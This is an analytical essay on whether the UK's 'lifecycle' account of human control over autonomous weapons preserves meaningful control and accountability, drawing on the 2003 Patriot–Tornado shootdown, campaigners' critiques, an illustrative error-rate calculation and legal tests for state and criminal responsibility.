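Trained people often resist bad advice from a machine, so the claim that people simply rubber-stamp its recommendations is too strong. A final check by a well-prepared soldier is probably worth having. But whether people resist bad advice also depends on their training, the information they receive and what they have heard about the system, and other people settle all of these before a soldier uses it.

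### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

Early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British aircraft after a person had decided to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun to descend towards its base. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and it launched a missile, believing it was acting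 in self-defence. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

The crew had followed its rules of engagement. The board named eight contributory factors, and none of them was simply a misjudgement by the crew in that minute. Here they are by lifecycle stage, although some could sit in more than one row:

| Stage | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Design | The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, and its cockpit might not warn the crew of some power failures. |
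| Training and firing doctrine | Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had trained on generic threats, and not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. |
| Rules of engagement | The rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. |
| Deployment | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. |
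| Mission planning | The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriots were. Instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. |
| Use | The Tornado's IFF did not answer, and its descent matched the computer's criteria. |

The board's list includes "autonomous" operation of the battery, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. In this engagement the Patriot was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used in Geneva, because the crew decided to launch. That makes the case more useful here, because it tests the safeguard of a human decision to launch, which many people want to add to autonomous weapons.

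The safeguard failed because the crew had little evidence against the computer's classification. The symbol was wrong, the IFF query seemed to confirm it, and the links that might have revealed a friendly aircraft were missing. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the crew's training discouraged waiting, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

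The accident is strong evidence that a human decision to fire is not enough, but much weaker evidence that earlier control is reliable, because people at every earlier stage had a chance to prevent it and none did. Ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working. The navigator checked the switches at the right times. A nearby British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet there is no firm evidence that the IFF answered any query during the mission.

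The lifecycle account also assumes that safeguards at one stage will catch mistakes made at another, which works best when the safeguards fail independently. Here, one late shipment of communications equipment may have weakened two safeguards. Without the equipment, the crew lacked a wider view of the airspace, and the board thought its absence might also have made the second set of IFF codes harder to obtain.

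Most of the remedies the ministry published concern stages before the engagement. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These are sensible changes that no amount of care by a Patriot crew could have replaced. The United States controlled the Patriot's own criteria, so British liaison officers could only follow up on what the Americans did about them.

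On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was lost, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the firing units into operating mode, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. Lewis lists missed opportunities before the launch, including the failure to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. But an early warning aircraft had also already reported the jet as friendly, and the operator had not looked at the available information. Better planning or a more attentive operator might have saved the pilot.

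Accident inquiries are also limited as evidence about the last human decision because they examine only the engagements that went wrong. If another Patriot crew that spring doubted a symbol and held its fire, no board had reason to write about it.

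## Why do critics say the account dilutes control over individual attacks?

Most critics of the British account accept that design, testing and training shape what a weapon can do. They doubt that decisions about a type of weapon can replace a judgement about an individual attack, and the UK has never clearly ruled this out. The word "dilution" covers several complaints, some of which the UK answers much better than others. Critics say that engineers and testers cannot make the judgement the law requires, and that one "attack" may grow to include a great many strikes. They also say that officials may accept less control at launch in return for more testing, and that nobody can say when control spread over so many stages has fallen too low.

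### The campaigners' letter and the ministry's reply

On 20 November 2020 the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote to the defence secretary, Ben Wallace. The signatories, who included people from Amnesty International UK, UNA-UK and Drone Wars UK, welcomed the UK's emphasis on human control (Article 36, *Letter to the UK government*, 2020). They also agreed with the UK's expert paper of that year that people should keep control over force in order to assign responsibility and preserve dignity.

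But they worried that the UK's view of control "may disproportionally focus on the early stages" of research and development. They wanted more attention to how people keep control over "actual, specific battlefield decisions". They proposed positive obligations to control where a weapon operates, for how long, and what it may target. They also asked which examples of good practice the UK would show other states, such as case studies of the limits crews set on sensor-based weapons already in service.

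British delegates had by then told the GGE that people can control a weapon by limiting its targets, where and for how long it operates, and the number of times it applies force. So the campaigners were partly asking the UK to require limits that it had already described as a means of control.

In the reply, dated 4 January 2021, a joint unit of the defence and foreign ministries promised that no British weapon would be capable of attacking targets without human control (UK Ministry of Defence, 2021). The unit then restated the lifecycle account, saying that the GGE should assess how people and machines interact "from development right through to end use" and that states should exchange good practice "mapped against this lifecycle".

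In their letter, the officials did not discuss whether the early stages carried too much weight, mention duties concerning place, time or targets, or offer a case study. The letter was short, so these omissions are only weak evidence of what the ministry thought. But the campaigners had asked about the balance between the stages, and the officials replied by referring again to the whole lifecycle.

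### Judging an attack before its circumstances exist

The legal complaint is that control exercised earlier cannot replace a decision made at the time of an attack. In *Article 36 statement on human control to the UN discussions*, Moyes (2019) told delegates that people must make their legal decisions about an individual attack in the circumstances prevailing at the time. Moyes separated "control by design", which concerns how a system works in the abstract, from "control in use", which depends on where and when someone uses it. An engineer can establish in advance that a profile fits a tank, but not whether civilians will be near the tank on the day of an attack.

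Further testing helps only a little, because testers have to think of a situation before they can test for it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey gave an example in the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). American marines in Afghanistan had caught a group of insurgents in an alley and were about to fire when they noticed the men were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let the men pass. Sharkey said that if developers trained a machine to spare anyone with a coffin, all insurgents would carry coffins.

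The story illustrates judgement on the spot well, but it is limited as evidence about the law. The insurgents may well have been lawful targets, in which case the marines showed restraint that the law did not require. The marines were also standing in the alley, where they could see the coffin. A gun crew ten miles away would not have seen it, and nobody thinks that ordinary artillery is unlawful for that reason.

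Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two members of an academic group that campaigns for robot arms control, criticise the view that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, they attribute this view to the Dutch government. They accept that control at the planning stage may work for deliberate targeting, where planners already know that a target exists and roughly where it is, but consider it much less useful for dynamic targeting, in which a force pursues targets that turn up.

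If planners release a weapon to find its own targets in an area where civilians are present, the state still owes those civilians a duty of care, but none of its people can influence what happens next. Amoroso and Tamburrini say this "drives a wedge" between the duty and the ability to comply with it. They think the problem is worst with loitering munitions, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while the weapon is searching. The ICRC, in a 2019 statement that they quote, likewise found that control "in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what IHL requires.

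These critics object to counting planning as control, even though it happens much closer to the strike than any engineering work. If a plan made the night before is too early to count as control, so is a test completed three years before.

Amoroso and Tamburrini do value the early stages. They want designers to give operators information they can understand, and instructors to teach them where a system is likely to fail. But they deny that training and design are a "panacea", and would reserve some decisions for people. They rank five levels of control:

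1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand.

These critics would require level 1 or 2 by default, though states could agree on exceptions, such as level 4 for guns that defend an occupied base against incoming shells. They consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control. The munition over the valley is at level 5, and no amount of testing would change that.

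That rule is clear, but if applied strictly, it would also exclude the anti-tank artillery round whose munitions search an area only 200 metres across.

The UK's best answer is that it never asked engineers to judge attacks. In its 2022 outline for a manual, it assigned the legal judgement to whoever decides on the attack. In 2024 it added that, once a weapon is deployed, accountability lies with its trained operators and with the commanders whose decisions govern its use. Developers must meet a specification that lets the user "rely on the autonomous capability in a way that supports accountability". On this view, testers give commanders a reliable basis for their own judgement.

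Boardman and McNeish describe the touchpoints as places where people may exert *or enable* human control. A tester who measures how often the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank enables control, and a commander who keeps the munition away from farms exerts it. British officials use the same words, "influence, direct or limit", for everyone in the lifecycle. Their policy would be harder to criticise if they adopted Boardman and McNeish's distinction.

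The UK has not said how much time may pass between a commander's judgement and the weapon's strike. At the GGE's online consultation in May 2025, a delegate from the campaign group Human Rights Watch said that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". According to Varella, this is because civilian harm and military advantage have to be weighed in a rapidly changing environment. Human Rights Watch did not specify a time limit either.

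Limits set in advance give operators only partial control over an attack. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, points out that the Harpy cannot fly beyond a set time or outside set boundaries, but it is apparently not designed to switch itself off if people unexpectedly come near the radar it is attacking. The limits restrict where a mistake can happen, but they don't enable the weapon to detect one.

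Sometimes a person has no later chance to act. Boardman and McNeish note that an enemy may jam communications, a missile may arrive too fast, or a force may have more machines than people to watch them. They conclude that prior control may then be the only feasible kind, but that it is meaningful only if people have allowed for the legal and ethical problems that might arise. This is a fair defence of the UK's position, but the condition is demanding, and it is harder to meet the longer the weapon flies and the busier the area beneath it.

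### How one attack can grow

Lawyers have no agreed measure of how large an attack may be, so a force could treat the launch of two hundred munitions over a province as a single attack. It could then make one judgement for all two hundred strikes without openly breaking a rule.

The organisation Article 36 (2016) predicted this kind of expansion. It argued that people can assess the risk to civilians more accurately when they consider specific events in a small area over a short time. If these weapons lead lawyers to accept ever larger attacks, those assessments become less accurate. Article 36 also argued on this basis against relying on legal weapon reviews. Reviewers ask whether forces could use a weapon within the existing rules, but the weapon itself may be changing how people interpret those rules.

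Richard Moyes repeated the concern to the Lords committee in June 2023. He said that as weapons operate over larger areas and for longer, with more complicated target profiles, the user's ability to predict what they will do "becomes diffuse". He put loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop on the boundary of what campaigners would accept. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who studies autonomous weapons at the University of Buckingham, called a related problem "agency dilution", in which a commander may have meaningful control "up top" while software further down determines the effects in ways the commander can't follow.

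Walker gave the example of two identical weapons that an army sends out on a Tuesday, one of which goes behind a hill. By Wednesday each has learned from different experiences, and the one behind the hill may have missed a software update, so the commander's two weapons are no longer the same. This danger applies only to weapons that learn or update in the field. A munition with a fixed profile would not change, although the traffic beneath it would still change.

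The UK can answer this complaint well by pointing to the limits its delegates had described by early 2020, for which Moyes gave them credit. Those are the right limits for keeping an attack small, and engineers can build them in. Enemark observes that people can change a choice more easily than an engineered feature, so control is weaker if someone can give it away by flicking a switch. A munition with fuel for one hour cannot search for a day, whatever its commander decides, so in this case an early decision protects control over the individual attack better than a later one.

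But the UK has not said how tight these limits must be. Its 2024 submission refers to commanders with "operational or tactical responsibility for the conduct of a campaign". That sentence is about accountability, so it would be unfair to read it as treating a campaign as one attack, but it doesn't rule that reading out. Eight years earlier, the organisation Article 36 had warned about legal judgements moving up to the operational level.

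### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Engineers build a recogniser, the part of the software that classifies vehicles as military or civilian. In its acceptance test, it correctly identifies 95% of military vehicles and misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles as military. The army launches enough munitions to strike every vehicle it classifies as military, and the recogniser checks each vehicle once.

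With 10 military and 10 civilian vehicles in the area, the army should expect an attack to hit an average of 9.5 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones, or about one civilian vehicle over ten attacks in the same conditions.

Now the army uses the same munitions over a busy district with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. It should still expect 9.5 correct strikes, but also 10 wrong ones. More than half of the strikes would then hit civilian vehicles, although the software is the same and the test result is still accurate.

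The commander could reduce the harm by drawing a smaller search area around the same military vehicles, with only 100 civilian vehicles inside it, or a reviewer could check each match before the strike. The table assumes that the reviewer never refuses a correct match.

| Situation | Civilian vehicles | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet valley, no reviewer | 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
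| Busy district, no reviewer | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| Busy district, reviewer stops 20% of errors | 1,000 | 9.5 | 8 | 46% |
| Busy district, reviewer stops 80% of errors | 1,000 | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |
| Smaller area, no reviewer | 100 | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Smaller area, reviewer stops 20% of errors | 100 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Smaller area, reviewer stops 80% of errors | 100 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

The expected number of wrong strikes is the number of civilian vehicles times the error rate times the share of errors the reviewer misses. With 1,000 vehicles and the better reviewer, that is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2.

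Different people determine each of those numbers. Engineers and testers are responsible for the error rate, and their work matters a great deal, because a recogniser with an error rate of 0.1% would hit one civilian vehicle in the busy district instead of ten. But their tests can't show how many civilian vehicles will be there. The commander determines that by choosing the area and the hour, and needs good information to choose well. If the smaller area actually contains 500 civilian vehicles, the army should expect five wrong strikes.

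The reviewer's contribution varies most. A reviewer who stops 20% of errors in the busy district leaves eight wrong strikes, while limiting the weapon to a smaller area leaves one, even with no reviewer. This supports the UK's case against relying on human approval alone, but it doesn't justify relying on controls set during development, because the commander narrows the area at the time of use.

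Limiting the number of munitions reduces the total harm but does not make any single strike more likely to be right. If the army sends only five over the busy district without a reviewer, and they meet vehicles in random order, about 2.6 of the five strikes will be wrong on average.

The calculation also leaves out much of what the law requires. It counts hitting an empty van and hitting a full bus as one error each, and hitting a real tank beside a crowded clinic as a success. A commander could therefore reduce the expected errors almost to zero and still order a disproportionate attack.

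### Trading one stage against another

Because the error rate is multiplied by the amount of civilian traffic, cutting either one to a tenth has the same effect over the busy district. Critics fear that officials will use this to justify less control, for example by letting software with a tenth of the error rate search where there is ten times the civilian traffic.

Some trades of this kind are reasonable. Armed forces already make them with ordinary weapons, for instance when they use a more accurate bomb closer to civilians than they would a less accurate one. So critics can't object to every trade between stages.

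However, better testing cannot always make up for looser control during an attack. Testers measured the error rate on particular vehicles in particular conditions, and it may be much higher in a district full of unfamiliar farm machinery. The law also requires attackers to take every feasible precaution, so a commander who could halve the search area without losing any military advantage cannot refuse to do so because the software is reliable. Nor can testing replace knowing, at the time of the attack, that a bus is coming down the road.

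The organisation Article 36, which objects to the account, also relies on several stages. In 2016 it wrote that technology, information, timely judgement and accountability "cumulatively contribute" to human control. But it wanted tests of sufficiency in each area, so that strength in one could not make up for weakness in another. It added that a commander's information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings may come from many people and systems, but must come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement.

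The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS partly follows this structure. It lists legal reviews, further reviews of significant modifications, and context-appropriate human judgement and control as separate things that states should ensure, so completing a review does not satisfy the provision on control. But that provision allows control to come from anywhere "across the lifecycle", so a state could still make the same exchange within it.

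The UK's 2024 submission comes close to denying that it would allow such dilution. It requires human involvement in both development and use, and calls for acquisition, testing and approval processes that allow "no dilution in functionality or accountability", but that phrase does not mention control. A crew that decided only to launch a weapon over a whole province would be involved in its use and accountable for it, but might have very little control over whom it hit.

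Britain's experience with the Brimstone missile is more reassuring. The original version searched for targets without a person selecting them. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force sought a modification that would let people select the target with a laser. One case from before the lifecycle account can't show how officials would behave under it, but it does show that they can still seek more human control over a weapon after it has been approved.

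### A standard that nobody can breach

It is much harder to tell whether a government has broken the lifecycle standard than whether a driver has broken a speed limit, because the standard depends on the combined effect of ten stages and the government has never said how much control they must provide in total.

Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign raised this problem soon after the ministry published its 2022 policy. In a statement that appeared as Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, they welcomed the recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable. They were also glad that the policy did not repeat the old definition about understanding higher-level intent. But they complained that "context appropriate human involvement" could "mean almost anything", and listed what the policy omitted:

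- control over how long a weapon operates and over how wide an area
- the user's understanding of target profiles, including what might trigger the weapon by mistake
- whether machines may identify people and automatically fire on them
- how anyone should assess whether human involvement is appropriate

The first two omissions correspond to numbers in the calculation. Area and duration largely determine how many civilian vehicles the weapon meets, and a user who understands the profile knows roughly how often it will mistake them for targets. An official who had only the 2022 policy could not say whether the launch over the busy district was acceptable, and would have to look elsewhere, for instance at what British delegates had said in Geneva.

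The UK's main answer to this criticism is the law. In 2024 the government wrote that human control must be sufficient to satisfy its obligations under international humanitarian law, and that the law has no gap on autonomy. These obligations do set a minimum for control. A commander who launched an attack expecting to hit as many civilian vehicles as military ones would almost certainly break the rules on distinction and proportionality, whatever the policy on human involvement.

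Moyes accepted in 2023 that legal reviews are important, but told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that existing law sets no benchmarks for how well users must understand a weapon or how far they must limit its area and duration. The law would condemn the launch over the busy district once someone had worked out the likely result, but it does not clearly require the commander to have the information needed to do so. Moyes added that he did not feel "a million miles away from UK officials" on the concepts, and that the main difference was over making international rules.

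British officials also argue that contexts vary too much for a single standard. That is a good reason not to set the same maximum search area for the open sea and a town, but it doesn't justify having no requirement. States could require every commander to set an area and a time limit before launch, and to record an estimate of the civilian traffic within them. This rule would not prescribe any numbers, but it would still be clear when a commander had broken it.

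A Human Rights Watch delegate disputed the idea of context more directly in May 2025, saying that the level of human judgement and control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". If the enemy jams radio links in a town, for example, an official who starts from the context might conclude that supervision is impossible there and accept less of it. On the Human Rights Watch view, the jamming would mean that the army should not use the weapon there.

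Without a minimum, real control is also hard to distinguish from what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal human control", in which people take part mainly to satisfy a policy and can barely affect the outcome. On a list of stages, a reviewer who stops 80% of errors and one who stops 20% would both count as human involvement. The UK's 2018 working paper, as Amoroso and Tamburrini quote it, offered human control as "an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority". Outsiders could not hold the government to that guarantee without knowing what counts as a failure.

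Delegates in Geneva have considered wording that would come closer to a test. An earlier rolling text called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. "Adequately" is vague, but a weapon whose crew could not predict its effects would fail. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to the line's removal from the later draft and asked for its return. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will run until 2028 without a treaty mandate, so a binding minimum is unlikely soon. Until states agree on a firmer standard, the British government will decide how much control is enough, within any limits existing law imposes.

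## Who answers when a weapon approved at every stage goes wrong?

Suppose a crew launches the munition over the valley at harvest time, and it kills a farmer on a tractor. Investigators review each stage. The supplier's engineers had trained the software on thousands of vehicles, but few were tractors. Testers found that it mistook one tractor in a hundred for a tank, and put the figure in an annex. Lawyers approved the munition for open country with little civilian traffic, but did not define "little". An instructor mentioned tractors once, at the end of a long day. The commander relied on a traffic estimate from the spring. Each person followed the rules or was only slightly careless, and it is hard to say any one of them deserves blame for the death.

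### Small faults and missing knowledge

When so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible, ethicists call it the problem of many hands. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how this happens in companies. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military AI, cites four barriers to accountability in computing that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996: many hands, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it.

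Some invented numbers show why blame is hard to divide. If all five groups do their work well, a launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a civilian. Each lapse doubles that chance, so five lapses raise it to 32 in 1,000. The instructor's poor lesson would have added only 1 in 1,000 to the risk if everyone else had been careful, but because the other four groups were careless too, it added 16 in 1,000. How much blame the instructor deserves depends partly on whether it was reasonable to rely on the others to do their work properly, and people in a large organisation usually have to rely on each other.

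In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called a "responsibility gap". A machine that learns may act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee, so society must either ban it or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for machines "over which they could not have sufficient control" (quoted in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, 2022).

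In the farmer's case, the testers knew about the tractors, so better communication might have prevented the death. It would not have helped if the munition had learned to attack tractors after entering service, because nobody would have had that information to pass on.

### What the law asks of the state

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) examines how the law can hold states responsible and individuals criminally liable after an incident.

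A state is responsible when people acting for it breach one of its international obligations. State responsibility suits the problem of many hands because investigators can look at how the whole organisation made its decisions without having to find one guilty person. Soldiers and ministry officials act for the UK. An engineer at a private supplier does so only when working on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the engineer's conduct as its own. But the UK would still be responsible for its own failure if it bought the munition without an adequate legal review.

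The farmer's death would not automatically be a breach. The United States has argued that unintended harm to civilians from a malfunction does not in itself violate IHL. Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, even when the cause is a malfunction. Much depends on how much care the law required, which some lawyers would judge by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. The UK accepted in 2024 that states are responsible for the unlawful use of weapons, but did not say how it would treat a malfunction.

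The duties to review weapons, train soldiers in IHL and provide legal advisers are also hard to enforce. They mostly require a state to make a proper effort, and there is no agreed measure of how much effort is enough. Bo and colleagues add that other states rarely pursue a breach of these duties unless it is connected with an unlawful attack.

### What a criminal court would need to prove

Criminal liability depends heavily on what a person knew and intended. Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if someone makes it "wilfully". The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court uses the word "intentionally". The table shows how both standards apply to a commander who launches the munition, based on the ICRC's reading of the protocol and a common scholarly reading of the statute.

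| The commander's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to kill farmers | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Is practically certain that the munition will attack farmers | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Knows of a serious risk and accepts it | Sufficient (recklessness) | Probably not sufficient, but disputed |
| Does not know of the risk, but should | Not sufficient (negligence) | Not sufficient |
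| Could not have known | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |

A commander who knew the error rate and knew that fifty tractors would cross the valley might belong in the third row. The same launch could then be a war crime under one treaty and not under the other. A commander who never learned about the tractors was negligent at most. Neglecting to check the target can breach the IHL duty of precaution, but is not in itself a war crime. Some states, however, prosecute negligent conduct under national law or punish it through military discipline.

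Command responsibility has a lower threshold. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that the commander "knew or [...] should have known" about. But subordinates must have committed those crimes, and a munition cannot commit a crime. If nobody in the crew committed one either, the doctrine does not apply. Some lawyers compare the weapon to a subordinate, but the comparison fits badly with the GGE's principle that states should not treat such weapons as if they were human.

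The crew members face the same tests of intent and knowledge as their commander. Lawyers also disagree about whether crew members who could have called the munition off can commit the crime by failing to stop an unlawful attack.

A developer or official is more likely to face a charge of assisting a war crime than of committing one. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew of the armed conflict and that the work would assist the crime. The Rome Statute also requires that the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who left out tractors because of a deadline had no such purpose, and may have finished the work years before the war began.

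In the farmer's case, probably nobody would be guilty of a war crime, although the UK might be responsible as a state. People should not readily be imprisoned for small mistakes, so this outcome is not necessarily a defect in criminal law. But the UK needs more than criminal trials to keep its promise of accountability.

### The mock inquiry

Jayanti and Avin used a fictional case, in which a civilian is killed in Egypt, to investigate how people might assign accountability for such a death. They worked with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They adapted the case from a wargaming scenario published by the research organisation RAND, tested it in a role-play with experts in Cambridge and then revised it.

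For the mock parliamentary inquiry, Jayanti and Avin interviewed each of the 18 experts for between 45 and 120 minutes. The experts' fields included military strategy, procurement, weapons development, international humanitarian law, British military law, ethics and robotics. Jayanti and Avin asked them who was accountable, what explanations those people owed, what information an inquiry would need, and whether the weapon's autonomy would leave foreseeable gaps.

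They used the answers to identify eight stages at which people can intervene. The middle column below gives some of the decisions they list, and the last column applies each stage to the farmer's death.

| Stage | Decisions at this stage | What an inquiry might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Military need | Whether the need is real, and which technology to choose | Did the army need a munition that searches alone? |
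| Technical design | Whether to build for general or specific use; how to document known failures | Did engineers record the shortage of tractor pictures? |
| Human-computer interaction | What data to show operators and what to log | Could the crew see the error rate before launch? |
| Testing | Which conditions and unexpected situations to try | Did testers try harvest traffic? |
| Procurement | Legal review, cost against performance, provision for training | Did officials accept a cheaper sensor, and record why? |
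| Deployment | What to tell commanders about limits and past performance | Who told the commander about tractors? |
| Engagement | How to keep operators aware and hand over control | Did an earlier crew mention the harvest? |
| Performance feedback | How to report faults and improve the system | Had another unit reported a near miss? |

Jayanti and Avin conclude that "assessing accountability is in the details". They criticise the debate on meaningful human control for concentrating on the final targeting decision, which they consider important but only a fraction of human control. They list private contractors among the main parties at all eight stages except deployment and engagement. An inquiry that questioned only the crew and its commander would therefore miss many of the people who shaped the weapon.

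They also want governments to recognise that some technical choices are political. For example, the setting for how closely a vehicle must match the stored profile determines how many tanks the munition will miss and how many tractors it will hit. An engineer can calculate that trade-off, but a minister or senior officer should probably choose the setting.

The study is better evidence about where to look for the causes of a failure than about who should answer for it. Jayanti and Avin don't report how the experts divided responsibility for the death in Egypt, or how many held the commander mainly responsible. Their recommendation of "shared responsibility" could worsen the problem of many hands if nobody specifies each person's share. Their criticism of meaningful human control is also too broad, since the organisation Article 36 had included reliable technology and the accountability of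 the wider system among the concept's key elements.

The sample was small and the case fictional. The experts' ideas of future weapons sometimes contradicted each other, so they may not all have been judging the same machine. When Jayanti and Avin published the work in November 2020, they said it highlighted "key gaps" that militaries should address. The 2024 version still calls the findings preliminary and says the full report is in preparation.

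### Accountability before and after deployment

*UK Intervention*, a 2023 statement to the GGE on responsibility and accountability, says that the UK builds accountability measures into the whole lifecycle, from the first concept through development, legal assessment and acceptance into service to the decision to deploy. It places accountability after deployment with the trained operators and in the decisions of commanders at every level and "the specialists who advise them". The chain of command enforces this accountability through orders, directives and standard procedures.

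The UK government repeated much of this in its 2024 submission, where it also denied that the lifecycle approach shifts command accountability on to developers. A commander who ignores a warning about tractors therefore cannot blame the supplier. The government also changed its wording to say that commanders have their responsibility "with specialist advice", and it no longer described the advisers as accountable for their decisions. This change may be only editorial, but it would matter to an adviser who had wrongly told the commander that the valley was empty.

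The UK Ministry of Defence states in JSP 936, its own rulebook, that an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". The people who govern a project must identify who is responsible for each factor that contributes to that behaviour, such as the correctness of the training data.

These positions are compatible if the engineer answers for the data and the commander answers for the launch. If the data were bad but the launch was reasonable, JSP 936 would give investigators the name of the person responsible for the data, while the 2024 submission would point them to the operators and commanders for what happened after deployment. Neither document explains whether the person responsible for the data must answer for the farmer's death or only for the bad data.

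### Can a commander fairly answer for someone else's specification?

Commanders have always answered for weapons they did not design. An artillery officer needs to know how far a shell's fragments travel, but not the shell's chemistry. It is fair to hold the officer responsible because they know enough to decide whether to fire and can choose not to.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, sets out similar conditions for moral responsibility. A person must be free and able to make the decision, know enough to make it, and be able to foresee its consequences reasonably well. Whether a commander meets them depends less on who wrote the specification than on what the commander could learn from it. The farmer's death might have happened in any of these ways:

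- The commander knew the error rate and the number of tractors, and launched anyway with no pressing reason. Blame is fair.
- The testers knew the error rate, but nobody passed it on. The commander is at fault only if a competent commander would have asked. Those who kept the figure to themselves bear at least as much of the blame.
- The tests were thorough, but the farmer drove a new model that nobody had thought to include. Blaming the commander would be unfair, and so would blaming the tester.

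The British position makes the commander accountable in every one of these cases. The British statements of 2023 and 2024 do not distinguish between having to explain what happened and help put it right, and being punished for it. Armies reasonably expect commanders to explain and help put things right even when they did nothing wrong, but punishing the commander in every case is much harder to defend.

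In the third case the state is the best party to answer, for instance by compensating the family, because it chose to field the weapon and can bear the cost. Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, sees difficulties throughout a weapon's life cycle and argues for a mechanism to assign accountability. Deciding in advance that the state will pay would be one modest way to do this, and would not require finding a guilty individual.

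An objection to linking blame to knowledge is that it rewards commanders who avoid asking questions. The remedy is to specify what they must know. Bo and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about whether that includes the weapon's inner workings or only its effects. Effects seem the better test, because a commander can use the weapon's error rate on tractors but probably can't use a description of the software's layers. Bo and colleagues also think users may assume that people at earlier stages acted in good faith. If the conditions from a legal review reach the weapon's manual, a launch outside those conditions can help prove what the commander knew or intended.

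Devitt would involve commanders earlier. She models her proposal on advance care directives, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. Commanders would work with a weapon during development, simulations and trials, then sign an "advance control directive" authorising how it may behave. Simulations could slow down a very fast system, or speed up a slow one, so that people could follow its decisions.

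This would make it fairer to hold commanders responsible, since they would have examined and accepted the behaviour themselves. But the officer who signs the directive may have moved to another post before the launch, so each new commander would need to repeat at least some of the work. The medical comparison is imperfect because a patient consents to treatment of their own body, while a commander authorises force against other people. And a directive can cover only situations that someone anticipated, and no one would have anticipated the new tractor.

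### Records, training and feedback

In April 2018, British delegates called for a record of who took each decision. They suggested that accountability might even improve, because an autonomous system's automatic recordings could give investigators better evidence.

That is plausible for a gun on a ship, but less so for the munition over the valley. If it has no radio link, whatever its sensor recorded will probably be destroyed with it. Investigators would have to rely on records from before the launch. To judge the commander fairly, they would need at least:

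- the version of the software and the target profile
- the test results, including known weaknesses, and the conditions set by the legal review
- what instructors had taught the commander and crew about those weaknesses
- the area, time limit and number of munitions that the commander chose
- the estimate of civilian traffic, its date and its source
- any advice the commander received, and any safer option the commander rejected

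JSP 936 already covers part of this list by requiring that information about known errors and weaknesses accompany every AI model developed for real use. But the ministry concedes that with machine learning, engineers often cannot trace the detailed software back to the system's requirements. An investigator may be able to show that the munition failed to meet its specification without finding the decision that caused the failure.

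Bo and colleagues recommend routine administrative investigations, which establish the facts and can identify failings that fall short of a crime. Criminal investigators looking for one person with a guilty mind could close the farmer's case quickly, while administrative investigators could ask why the error rate was in an annex. Outsiders may still find it hard to check the findings, since states usually investigate themselves and don't have to share the evidence.

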